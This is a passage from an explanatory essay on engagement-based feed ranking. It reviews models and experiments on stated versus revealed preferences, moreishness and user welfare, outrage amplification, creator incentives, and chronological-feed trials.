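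But a considered answer can also be snobbish. Someone may ask for documentaries because she wants to be the kind of person who watches them, and then find them dull. The answer can also be uninformed, as when someone dismisses a kind of video she has never watched. And people give these answers before they have to sit through what they asked for. A joke that makes someone laugh at the end of a bad day has done her some good, even if she would never have asked for it. In the earlier experiment on actual and ideal preferences, people enjoyed recommendations based on their actual preferences more than those based on their ideal ones, and it would be odd to give that enjoyment no weight.

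The time limits raise the same difficulty. If participants had kept to them, their use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day from its earlier level. The actual drop was much smaller, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. Some of these extensions were probably lapses. Others may have happened because the limit was too strict or a friend wrote just as time ran out, and the records don't distinguish these from lapses.

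We can partly check people's plans by looking at how they feel after following them. Participants who were paid to use the apps less scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they concentrated better and were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. So people who think they should use their phones less seem likely to concentrate better if they do, but this experiment gives little evidence that they would be happier. It lasted only a few weeks, and its well-being measures also came from surveys.

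Reflection therefore deserves more weight when people know the alternatives and have to live with the result. Setting a limit on one's own phone after years of using it meets that standard reasonably well, while ticking "Yes" beside a tweet in a questionnaire meets it poorly. People may not have a settled view for a survey to measure. According to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), researchers know little about how users trade off the different things they want from a news feed.

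### Which measures agree, and what would settle it

Survey answers about time are fairly reliable. In the phone experiment, people who used the limits more tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. Both treatments had more positive effects on people who had said at the start that they wanted to use their phones less. That these answers predicted who would benefit suggests people weren't giving them just to sound virtuous.

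In the experiment with students, those who said they would prefer a world without the platform also tended to offer more money for everyone to leave it, but the overall percentages don't match. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% would pay for a collective break. For Instagram, more people preferred a world without it (57%) than would pay for a break (46%). A world without TikTok is a bigger change than four weeks without it on campus, which may explain part of the difference. Surveys may therefore be better at identifying who is dissatisfied than at measuring how many people are.

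None of this shows that people's answers about individual posts are equally reliable, because the limits and the offers to leave applied to whole apps.

An adequate test would have to compare feeds that people had used. Uğurel and Yabe note that we can't observe what a user would have experienced without a recommendation. Random assignment solves this problem for groups, but not for individuals. Researchers could give people a few weeks with a feed ranked by engagement and a few weeks with one ranked by their own ratings of posts, in random order. They would record what people did and felt, and ask them the next day which posts had been worth their time. Participants would then choose their feed for the following month, with some money at stake, and say separately which feed they would choose if all their friends had to use the same one.

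If people spent longer on the engagement feed but paid to have the other feed, that would be strong evidence that their behaviour was a poor guide to what they wanted. If they rated the engagement feed's posts poorly but still chose it in advance, knowing both feeds, the ratings would be the more doubtful measure. If they chose the engagement feed for themselves but the other feed for everyone, social pressure would be a more likely explanation than impulse for the gap between what they said and did.

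## When does raising engagement leave users worse off?

People may stay longer on a feed because it has got better or because it has become harder to leave. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model of browsing that separates the two. In the model, the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm therefore comes from misreading users' behaviour, and would remain even if the platform had no interest in advertising revenue.

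### A session in two phases

The model splits a user into two decision-makers. Her deliberate self, or System 2, gets something from each item in the feed until she has had enough. Her impulsive self, or System 1, sometimes carries her on to the next item whether or not she still wants it. Four quantities describe the session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her deliberate self while she is still interested.
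- *q*, the span, is the chance after each item that her deliberate self would still benefit from the next one.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the chance after each item that impulse carries her on.
- *W* is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the time an item takes.

The first phase lasts as long as she is interested. After each item she is still interested with probability *q*, so the expected number of items *N* satisfies *N* = 1 + *qN*, which gives *N* = 1/(1 − *q*). She gains *v* and loses *W* with each item. Impulse makes no difference in this phase, because she would have carried on anyway.

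In the second phase she has had enough, and only impulse keeps her there. It may fail at once, so the expected number of further items *M* satisfies *M* = *p*(1 + *M*), which gives *M* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Each of these items costs her *W* and brings her nothing. Adding the two phases gives her expected utility and the expected length of her session:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}\qquad\qquad\text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

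If the utility would be negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the app.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9. She wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness *p* | Items she wants | Further items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
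| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | She stays away (a visit would last 19) | 0 (a visit would give −4) |

A platform that measured only session length would see sessions steadily lengthen until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues liken her quitting to going "cold turkey". They prove that when feeds differ only in moreishness, the one with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility, so she would be just as well off without it.

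### Why session length can't tell the difference

A rise from 10 items to 14 could also come from content that stays interesting for longer. With *p* = 0 and *q* at about 0.93, the user would see 14 items and want all of them, and her utility would rise from 5 to 7, whereas with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.9 she also sees 14 items but her utility falls to 1. Raising *v* from 1.5 to 2 in the original feed would double her utility to 10, but she would still see 10 items, because value affects engagement in this model only through her decision to visit.

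Even if the platform knew the length of every session, and not just the average, it couldn't determine how well off the user is. Span and moreishness affect session length in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. Yet if *v* is 4, a feed with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 gives her a utility of 26, while one with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9 gives her 6.

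Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the one that is best for the user in only two ways (their Theorem 4.1). Either the most engaging feed is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. If it is no more moreish, its extra length must come from the first phase, so its span is longer. If the user still gets less out of that longer phase, each item must be worth less to her.

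Second, raising engagement can leave users worse off even when they aren't acting on impulse. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. A short series of videos has *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5, so she watches two on average and gains 4. A padded series has *v* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.9, so she watches ten on average and gains 2. Ranking by viewing time favours the padded series. Critics who attribute all wasted time to compulsion overlook this case, in which she is fully in control of what she watches.

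Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging feed is nearly the best one for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.1, every available feed has a value within 0.05 of 1.5, and the user views 10 items on the best feed, that feed is worth about 5 to her. By their formula, she would lose at most about 1.2 if she were given the most engaging feed instead. Most of that possible loss comes from the small differences in value, which add up over a session.

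### When value and moreishness rise together

Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too, so Kleinberg and colleagues let value increase with moreishness. With *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9 as before, but *v* = 1.5 + *p*, utility is 5 at *p* = 0, rises to about 9.7 at *p* = 0.68, and then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.93. The session grows from 10 items at *p* = 0 to 12.2 where utility peaks and 24.3 at the last point where the user still visits.

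So the user gains a lot over the first two extra items and loses all of that gain over the next twelve. A platform that tested its changes one at a time would find early on that engagement and satisfaction rose together, and might conclude that they always do. How long they rise together depends on how fast an item's value increases with its moreishness. In this example, if each unit of moreishness added less than 0.1 to an item's value, the user would lose from the start.

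So banning everything moreish would be a mistake. At *p* = 0.8 she spends four items' worth of time longer than she wants to, yet she is much better off than with the feed that never keeps her longer than she wants. Measures of unwanted time also can't be converted into measures of harm without knowing how good the rest of the session was. In the first table, unwanted items make up 29% of the session at *p* = 0.8, close to the 31% of use that Allcott and colleagues, using a different model, attribute to self-control problems. Those items cancel 80% of what she would otherwise have gained with *v* = 1.5, but would cancel only 20% with *v* = 3.

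### What else a platform could look at

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to find out whether raising engagement leaves their users worse off. A platform could check whether the changes that raised engagement also raised satisfaction. It could also survey users after each session and check whether they were more satisfied with long sessions than with short ones.

The second comparison can mislead. The researchers prove that if span exceeds moreishness, longer sessions are better on average beyond a certain length. This holds in the worked case even at *p* = 0.8, where the user has lost most of her benefit. Sessions of 10 items leave her slightly worse off than not visiting, while sessions of 20 give her about 1.1 and sessions of 40 about 8.5. A very long session usually means that she stayed interested for a long time. The platform would therefore see its happiest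 users in its longest sessions even if it had made everyone worse off by raising *p*.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people on one platform came back sooner after longer sessions. The pattern held at all nine cut-offs tested, from 2 to 38 minutes. With a cut-off of 20 minutes, the typical gap before the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after the longer sessions. This counts against the idea that long sessions usually end in regret, but the comparison was observational, and heavy users may have both longer sessions and shorter gaps. The paper also found that saving items and exploring them in depth were better signs that people would keep using the platform than large amounts of shallow browsing, which were often misleading.

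In the model, whether people visit is more informative than how long they stay, because the deliberate self decides whether to visit. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), discussed earlier, uses return visits for a similar reason. Suppose users differ only in *W*, the value of what else they could be doing. In the worked case, everyone with *W* below 1.5 visits when *p* = 0. When *p* = 0.9, only those with *W* below about 0.79 visit, and they stay for 19 items. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors would therefore be a warning sign. An average over active users would hide the loss, because the people who still visit are those with the least rewarding alternatives.

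Design features can also help show whether people are staying on impulse. A suggested break gives them a chance to think about whether to continue, so if many leave as soon as they see one, impulse was probably keeping them there. Autoplay makes it easier to keep watching without thinking. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, people are probably more likely to keep watching the gossip on impulse. Both inferences depend on the designer being right about how the feature affects people.

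### Temptation and the alternatives

In the Kleinberg model, the user decides when to stop. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, looked instead at which item she picks. In their model, every item has some enrichment, meaning the value she would really like to maximise, and some temptation, meaning an immediate appeal that is separate from that value. She chooses the option with the highest score:

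$$\text{choice score}=\lambda\times\text{enrichment}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{temptation}$$

Here *λ* is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. Her options always include something outside the platform. Take someone with *λ* = 0.25 and these invented values:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 4 | 5.25 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
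| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Elsewhere: scrolling another app | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Elsewhere: studying for an exam | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |

If her alternative is the other app, recommending the documentary fails, because she scrolls instead and gets 1. A system that learns from clicks recommends cat videos, which give her 2. The science show would give her 6, but only if the cat videos aren't next to it, since she would pick those. An extra recommendation can therefore harm her, which can't happen in models where people choose what is best for them. If her alternative is studying, everything on the platform makes her worse off, so recommending nothing is best for her.

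Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, each time, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user would otherwise do. One of them had learned from experience that the alternatives matter, having rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

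The researchers then simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items. Their strategy gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by users' impulses (clicks or temptation) also beat ranking by their considered preferences (ratings or enrichment), because it kept them away from the less enriching alternatives.

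All of this evidence is simulated. Anwar and colleagues also ran a test with real film ratings from the MovieLens site, but they had to generate the choices themselves. They also assumed that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it, which is one of the things critics of engagement need to show. The strategy requires the platform to know how good people's alternatives are, which they suggest measuring with brief surveys. They say their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post in the feed is nearly the same as consuming it.

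### How much depends on the assumptions

Kleinberg and colleagues define moreishness by what people do, so it is distinct from emotion, and they say they don't rely on the psychological associations of the labels System 1 and System 2. Autoplay raises *p* without changing how any video makes people feel. An infuriating post could raise *p* or make someone close the app. A moving film may have a high *v*. The model therefore explains how engagement can depart from considered preference, but it gives no reason to think emotion is responsible. To show that it is, we would need evidence that emotional posts keep people scrolling after they want to stop. The experiment with edited Instagram photographs did not find that calmer pictures changed how long people stayed.

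The model also defines engagement only as session length, so it doesn't cover replies, which carried so much weight in Twitter's formula. It counts utility only as the deliberate self judges it, so any pleasure in the second phase is worth nothing by definition. Giving that pleasure some weight would make the losses smaller.

The model assumes enough foresight that users correctly judge what a visit is worth to them on average, even if they don't know *p* or *q*. That is why nobody in the model ends up worse off than without the platform. Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which suggests that real users sometimes misjudge this. If the user in the worked case believes that *p* is 0.8 when it is 0.9, she expects to gain 1, visits, stays for 19 items and loses 4. Because she doesn't go "cold turkey", the platform gets no warning. Treating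 *W* as fixed is also a simplification, since the students who wished that nobody had TikTok were worse off without it when everyone else was on it.

Users might also use foresight to train the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the Kleinberg model to people who choose what to engage with partly to influence what they see next. Suppose a listener wants calm music while she works, but a favourite singer distracts her. She plays ten songs at a time when the feed offers the singer and four when it offers calm music. If she always accepts the calm music, she must turn the singer down more than 60% of the time before calm music becomes the more engaging recommendation. Each time she turns the singer down, she misses songs she would have enjoyed.

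Shirali proves that this is worth it only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the algorithm pulls everyone else towards its own objective. Users don't need to look nearly as far ahead if they make a small deliberate effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. The result is theoretical and assumes that the platform interprets such signals correctly.

Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the content and the user stay fixed. In their model, every item comes from the same distribution, the feed doesn't adapt during the session, creators don't respond to what the platform rewards, and users don't form habits. But Allcott and colleagues found that using an app less now leads people to use it less later. If using it more also leads people to use it more later, a change that raises *p* today could raise it again next month without any further change to the feed.

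## Does repeated optimisation select for emotional content of low worth?

Kleinberg and colleagues held the content and the user fixed, but on a real platform both change. The ranking model learns from reactions to what it showed earlier, users notice which of their posts get likes, and publishers copy what did well. Critics fear that each round favours emotional posts a little more, until they crowd out better ones. Such a process can easily favour emotional posts, but it lowers the worth of what people see only if those posts are worth clearly less than others at the start or become so over time.

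### A selection calculation

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a post's engagement depends on its worth, its emotional force and chance:

$$\text{engagement}=0.3\times\text{worth}+0.6\times\text{emotion}+\text{noise}$$

Worth and emotion are in SDs, and the noise has a variance of 0.55. The platform shows people only the 1% of posts with the most engagement. If engagement follows a bell curve, those posts average 2.665 SD above the mean in engagement, a figure that breeders of plants and animals call the selection intensity. How far they lie above the mean in worth and in emotion depends on *r*, the correlation between the two among all available posts:

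$$\text{worth}=2.665\times\frac{0.3+0.6r}{\sqrt{1+0.36r}}\qquad\text{emotion}=2.665\times\frac{0.6+0.3r}{\sqrt{1+0.36r}}$$

| Correlation of worth and emotion | Emotion of selected posts | Worth of selected posts |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.75 | +1.22 |
| 0 | +1.60 | +0.80 |
| −0.3 | +1.44 | +0.34 |
| −0.5 | +1.32 | 0 |
| −0.7 | +1.20 | −0.37 |

Emotion rises in every row, but worth falls only if its correlation with emotion is below −0.5. The threshold is −0.5 because emotion counts twice as much as worth. If emotion counted three times as much, worth would start to fall at about −0.33.

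A platform can also select posts that are better than a random selection but worse than it could have chosen. If worth and emotion are unrelated, the selected posts are 0.80 SD above average in worth. This would rise to 1.00 SD if people's reactions didn't depend on emotion, and to 2.67 SD if the platform could observe worth directly.

If creators imitate the winners, and next month's posts inherit a tenth of the winners' advantage, the average post gains 0.16 SD in emotion and 0.08 SD in worth when the two are uncorrelated. When their correlation is −0.7, the average post gains 0.12 SD in emotion and loses about 0.04 SD in worth. Repetition therefore magnifies the effect of one round, and reverses its direction only if it changes the correlation or the weights. This might happen if, for example, creators with limited time start writing angrier posts instead of checking their facts.

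### How emotion and worth are related

Nobody has a good estimate of that correlation. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues comes closest. It found that stated preference correlated positively with pleasant emotion and weakly negatively with anger. Selecting about half of the available tweets by people's stated preferences lowered the anger in the selection by around 0.13 SD. By a rough calculation, a correlation of −0.5 would have lowered it by at least about twice as much.

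*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) used the same data to compare how angry a tweet's author seemed with how many likes the tweet had, which it treated as a rough sign of quality. The correlation was weak but positive, at 0.13 in the ranked feeds and 0.09 in the reverse-chronological ones. Among non-political tweets in the reverse-chronological feeds, it was close to zero. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, though, so the result may show only that anger attracts likes.

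Evidence from inside the companies is less reassuring. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies' experiments, cites a white paper by Cunningham and others (2025). They found that signals of content quality were associated with lower predicted engagement, although these signals can increase the number of users who stay in the long run. In the calculation above, engagement and worth are negatively related only when selection lowers worth, so this finding would put those platforms on the harmful side of the threshold.

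However, emotion may have little to do with why optimisation selects for content of low worth. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The removals that mattered most were of the terms against "adsfarm" content and clickbait, which doesn't have to be emotional.

Willingness to pay is another way to estimate worth. Capozza and colleagues describe a study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer (2026) that used quasi-random variation in when readers hit a newspaper's paywall. Readers were highly willing to pay for news about local politics and public health, and engagement data severely underestimated demand for investigative journalism.

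Studying only viral posts can also make emotional posts seem generally poor, even if they are not. Among the top 1% in the calculation, worth and emotion have a correlation of about −0.21 even when they are unrelated in the full pool, because a post with little worth needs more emotion to be selected.

### Rankers learn from what they have shown

A ranking model gets reactions only to posts that people have seen. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes two resulting problems. A post may have no likes because nobody saw it, and posts near the top attract attention whatever their merit. If a few early replies lead the model to overrate angry posts, it will show more of them and collect more replies. A platform can partly correct this by counting reactions per view or by showing some posts at random.

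This loop can weaken the link between popularity and worth even when emotion plays no part. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in which participants evaluated unknown artists' songs, which were ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, and a song's popularity varied widely between groups with identical settings. Quality, which the researchers measured in a separate group, predicted popularity poorly. In the calculation, this adds noise, which brings the worth of the selected posts closer to average but never below it.

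Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, modelled a case in which the loop lowers quality. People in the model want to know a fact, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. Each person has a rough idea of the answer, and each news item gives an answer that may be close to the truth or far from it. The platform ranks items by popularity, where a click counts as 1 and a "highlight" (a like or share) counts as *η*. People are more likely to click on items that rank highly or seem to agree with them. They highlight only items close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so more often.

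In another invented example, a moderate item has 100 clicks and 5 highlights, and an extreme one has 60 clicks and 20 highlights. If highlights don't count, the moderate item leads by 100 to 60. If each highlight counts as five clicks, the extreme item leads by 160 to 125. The higher position then brings it more clicks. Germano and colleagues show that raising *η* increases engagement but makes what people read more extreme and less accurate on average, an effect they call "crowding-out the truth".

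Publishers in the model do not change what they write, so ranking alone can produce the effect. But the result depends on assuming that people with extreme views highlight more, and the model does not include emotion. Angry people might also highlight more, but that would need separate evidence.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that suggests the effects of a small change can spread. The average user of the video platform gets about 400 videos a day, and a campaign altered the ranking of at most one of them. Total use rose by about 2% during the campaign week and use at night by nearly 15%, and some of the increase lasted for several weeks. The researchers concluded that the recommender had adapted to the campaign. These figures don't show whether people saw more emotional videos or worse ones. The most direct testimony on emotion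 is still the statement by X's former head of product that angry replies were bringing users more ragebait.

### Users learn from likes and reposts

People also adjust what they post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger dragged off a United Airlines plane. The researchers trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish.

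They then tested whether people expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets had received more likes and reposts. They controlled for how much each person tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received. If someone got twice the usual number of likes and reposts for outrage, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day.

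This effect is small, but Brady and colleagues argue that it can add up over time and across a network, and that politicians with many followers may see their feedback rise by much more than 100%. We can't simply compound 3% a day, though, because the estimate is for a doubling of feedback, which doesn't happen every day. Recent feedback also had less influence on people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their audience rewards. If so, the estimate understates the total effect of feedback over the years.

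The effect was more consistent for outrage than for negative language in general. Feedback on negative tweets predicted slightly more negativity among people who had tweeted about Kavanaugh, but not among those who had tweeted about the airline.

People who followed, or were followed by, users with more extreme politics expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and their outrage depended less on feedback. They may have learned from their feeds what others considered normal, or people inclined to outrage may have sought out such users. The tweets alone can't rule out the second explanation.

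Two experiments, each with 120 participants, give firmer evidence of cause and effect. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network, then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to post, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. In the second, outraged tweets got more likes for participants who had seen a mostly outraged feed, while neutral tweets got more for those who had seen a neutral one. Both groups learned to choose the better-rewarded kind, with the odds of choosing it rising per trial by about 3% for outraged tweets and 6% for neutral ones. The group that saw outrage had less to learn because most of them chose it from the start.

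People don't seem especially prone to learning outrage. They learn whatever gets likes, and online outrage often does. If a ranking model has learned to show outraged posts to more people, those posts will get more likes, which can lead users to express more outrage.

Neither the tweets nor the experiments show that the extra posts were worth less. The researchers point out that outrage can also promote cooperation and motivate people to work for social change. They measured the outrage expressed in the text rather than what the person felt, and they suggest that people may go on expressing outrage online after they stop feeling it. In the experiments, participants tried to get likes by picking tweets written by others, and getting likes is only one reason people post.

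### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by how many "meaningful social interactions" it expected them to produce. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal company documents, described the results. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

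Mark Zuckerberg said research had shown that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with others, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. The documents gave a second reason for the change, a decline in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. After the change, time on the platform did fall, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved.

Publishers and political parties noticed which posts the new ranking promoted. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was going viral. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" were supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff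 felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but in the end "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

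The people who complained had their own motives for blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame an algorithm. The 80% is one team's estimate of its own posts. Still, several parties in different countries gave the same account, and Facebook's data scientists concluded from their own research that publishers and parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism.

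The evidence on worth is mixed. In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. This is one of the few cases that combines more emotional posts, a ranking change and users' own judgement. But the surveys asked about whole feeds, so users may have been unhappy about something other than outrage. The ranking change also had benefits. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than material from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of emphasising comments and reshares outweighed these gains.

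Facebook defended the change in a memo, saying that its own and outside research had shown that meaningful contact with friends and family was better for people's well-being. It conceded that users had become more likely to see posts from a relative or old classmate with extreme views. A spokesman told the *Journal* that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

That objection is harder to apply to a comparison over time. Germano and colleagues compared survey respondents in Italy and the United States before and after the change. Compared with other respondents, those who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions and more hostile towards the other side. The comparison assumes that the two groups' attitudes would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is uncertain for years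 of such political upheaval. It also measures attitudes, not the worth of what people read. Trials that switched individual users' feeds for a few months found no such change in attitudes, possibly because everyone else on the platform kept the old ranking.

### What journalists do when attention pays

A few experiments have changed the incentives of professional writers. In one by Berger (2026), described by Capozza and colleagues, German journalists wrote more negative and more emotional headlines when they had a financial incentive to attract attention. In a matched experiment with readers, attention-grabbing headlines drew more attention, but readers learned less. Of these studies, Berger's comes closest to measuring emotion, engagement and worth together, if we accept learning as a measure of a news story's worth. It covered headlines at one point in time, so it shows what a first round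 of adaptation might look like.

Balbuzanov and others (2025) ran a field experiment with a Kenyan news outlet that paid some writers by the click and others by the piece. Those paid by the click produced less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories, and their language was less positive. Serra-Garcia (2026) ran an experiment in which freelance professionals in the United States summarised scientific studies. When they had an incentive to attract attention, their summaries were less informative but got more clicks.

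Some publishers have responded to online competition by becoming less sensational. Bhuller and others (2024) studied the spread of broadband in Norway, where newspapers' revenues fell sharply as readers moved online. Local papers cut their share of tabloid content and published more of the serious news that readers were less likely to find elsewhere. When readers can find sensational content anywhere, a publisher may do better by offering something different, especially if it relies on subscriptions.

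### When quality and clickbait rise together

The experiments with journalists suggest that writers give up substance to get attention. Immorlica and colleagues reach a different conclusion with a model in which creators compete for recommendations. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks such as clickbait or offensive language, which take less effort. Both raise engagement, but quality makes users better off while tricks make them worse off. Users refuse any item that would leave them worse off than if they hadn't looked at it. The platform recommends the item that would get the most engagement out of those a user would accept.

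In a simple version, suppose tricks are free and

$$\text{user's benefit}=\text{quality}-\text{tricks}+1\qquad\text{engagement}=\text{quality}+\text{tricks}$$

A creator who invests nothing in quality can add 1 unit of clickbait before users refuse the post, and one who invests 2 units can add 3. Since clickbait raises engagement and requires no investment, both creators add as much as users will accept. The higher-quality post therefore has more clickbait, and users get no benefit from either.

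A carefully researched article can carry an infuriating headline because the research makes readers put up with it, so a positive correlation between emotion and quality wouldn't show that users were well served. In this version, users would be better off with random recommendations, because creators would then have no reason to invest in tricks or quality, and a plain post would give users a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement is worse for users than random recommendation whenever all users tolerate tricks equally and would gain something from a post made with no effort. When users differ in their tolerance, either can be better.

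The model also implies that the quality of what people consume can fall when tricks take more effort, because creators then put less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. That would not necessarily help users, who gain nothing in the example above even though tricks there take no effort.

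The model assumes that tricks harm users, so it isn't evidence that emotional content harms them. It also assumes that people know what a post is worth to them before they open it. Clickbait works because they don't know this, so real users may end up worse off than if they hadn't opened the post.

### The experiment nobody has run

Lerman combines many of these ideas in a theory she calls functional misalignment. The theory builds on her point that feeds learn mostly from quick reactions. It adds that recommendations influence the behaviour platforms learn from next, and that across millions of users this produces polarisation and distress that can't be seen in any single prediction. If she is right, better predictions could make matters worse, because the model would get better at provoking reactions. Her paper contains no new data, and she calls for studies that follow people's behaviour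 and state of mind over time. The theory explains why feeds might become more emotional with each round of optimisation, but it doesn't establish that emotional posts are worth so much less than others that the average worth of what people see must fall.

The closest thing to a test of repeated optimisation is a simulation without human users. *CHASE* (2026) describes up to 20 rounds in which one language model ranked documents, a second rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Across six subject areas, the features that the ranking rewarded became less aligned with judged quality, though the pattern over time varied a lot between areas. The ranking model did not change, so the rewriting was enough to produce this effect. Weaker alignment does not necessarily mean that quality fell, however, and a language model may not reward what an angry or amused person would. The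 paper makes no claims beyond the 20 rounds.

A test on a real platform would have to track the emotion in posts, what people later thought the posts were worth, and what creators chose to make. The usual kind of trial can't show how creators would respond, because if a platform changes the ranking for, say, 1% of its users, creators will go on writing for the other 99%. The platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language, or change how it pays and promotes a random group of creators.

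A test of this would also have to run for a long time. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, changes to a social media ranking take about a month to have half of their eventual effect on the number of daily users, and creators may take longer to change their habits. A newsroom would be an easier place to start. Researchers could run the Kenyan trial again for a year and ask readers every month which stories had been worth their time.

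## What changes when feeds are ranked by other signals?

Platforms and researchers have tried replacing engagement-based ranking with either a newest-first feed or a ranking based on something else, such as a post's tone or the user's own values. Trials of newest-first feeds show what engagement-based ranking adds, but not what a better signal could do, because a newest-first feed doesn't select posts for quality.

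### Switching the ranking off

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users reverse-chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Over the three-month study, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

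The results partly favour the ranking, which held people's attention and kept some unreliable material away from them. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that the ranking limited unreliable material because Meta, which owns both platforms, demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. But the article also reports that the chronological feed cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half.

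The drop in time spent is harder to interpret because, in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people leave sooner both when a feed gets worse and when it gets easier to stop using. Users of the chronological feed may have missed posts they valued, or they may have stopped when they had seen enough.

The chronological feed did not significantly change people's political attitudes or knowledge. Two related trials also found no change in attitudes. One turned off reshares, which reduced both political news and news from untrustworthy sources, according to Fortune (2023). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the other, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed. As Milli and colleagues note, the chronological feed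 trial by Guess and colleagues did not capture any effect that ranking has on what people post. Attitudes to political parties are also poor evidence of whether users valued what they saw.

An older test inside Facebook gives a more direct sign of what users thought. In February 2018, a researcher at the company almost entirely switched off the ranking for 0.05% of users, according to leaked documents reported in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021). According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm*, engagement dropped significantly and people hid 50% more posts. They also spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting, so they saw more adverts and Facebook earned more from them.

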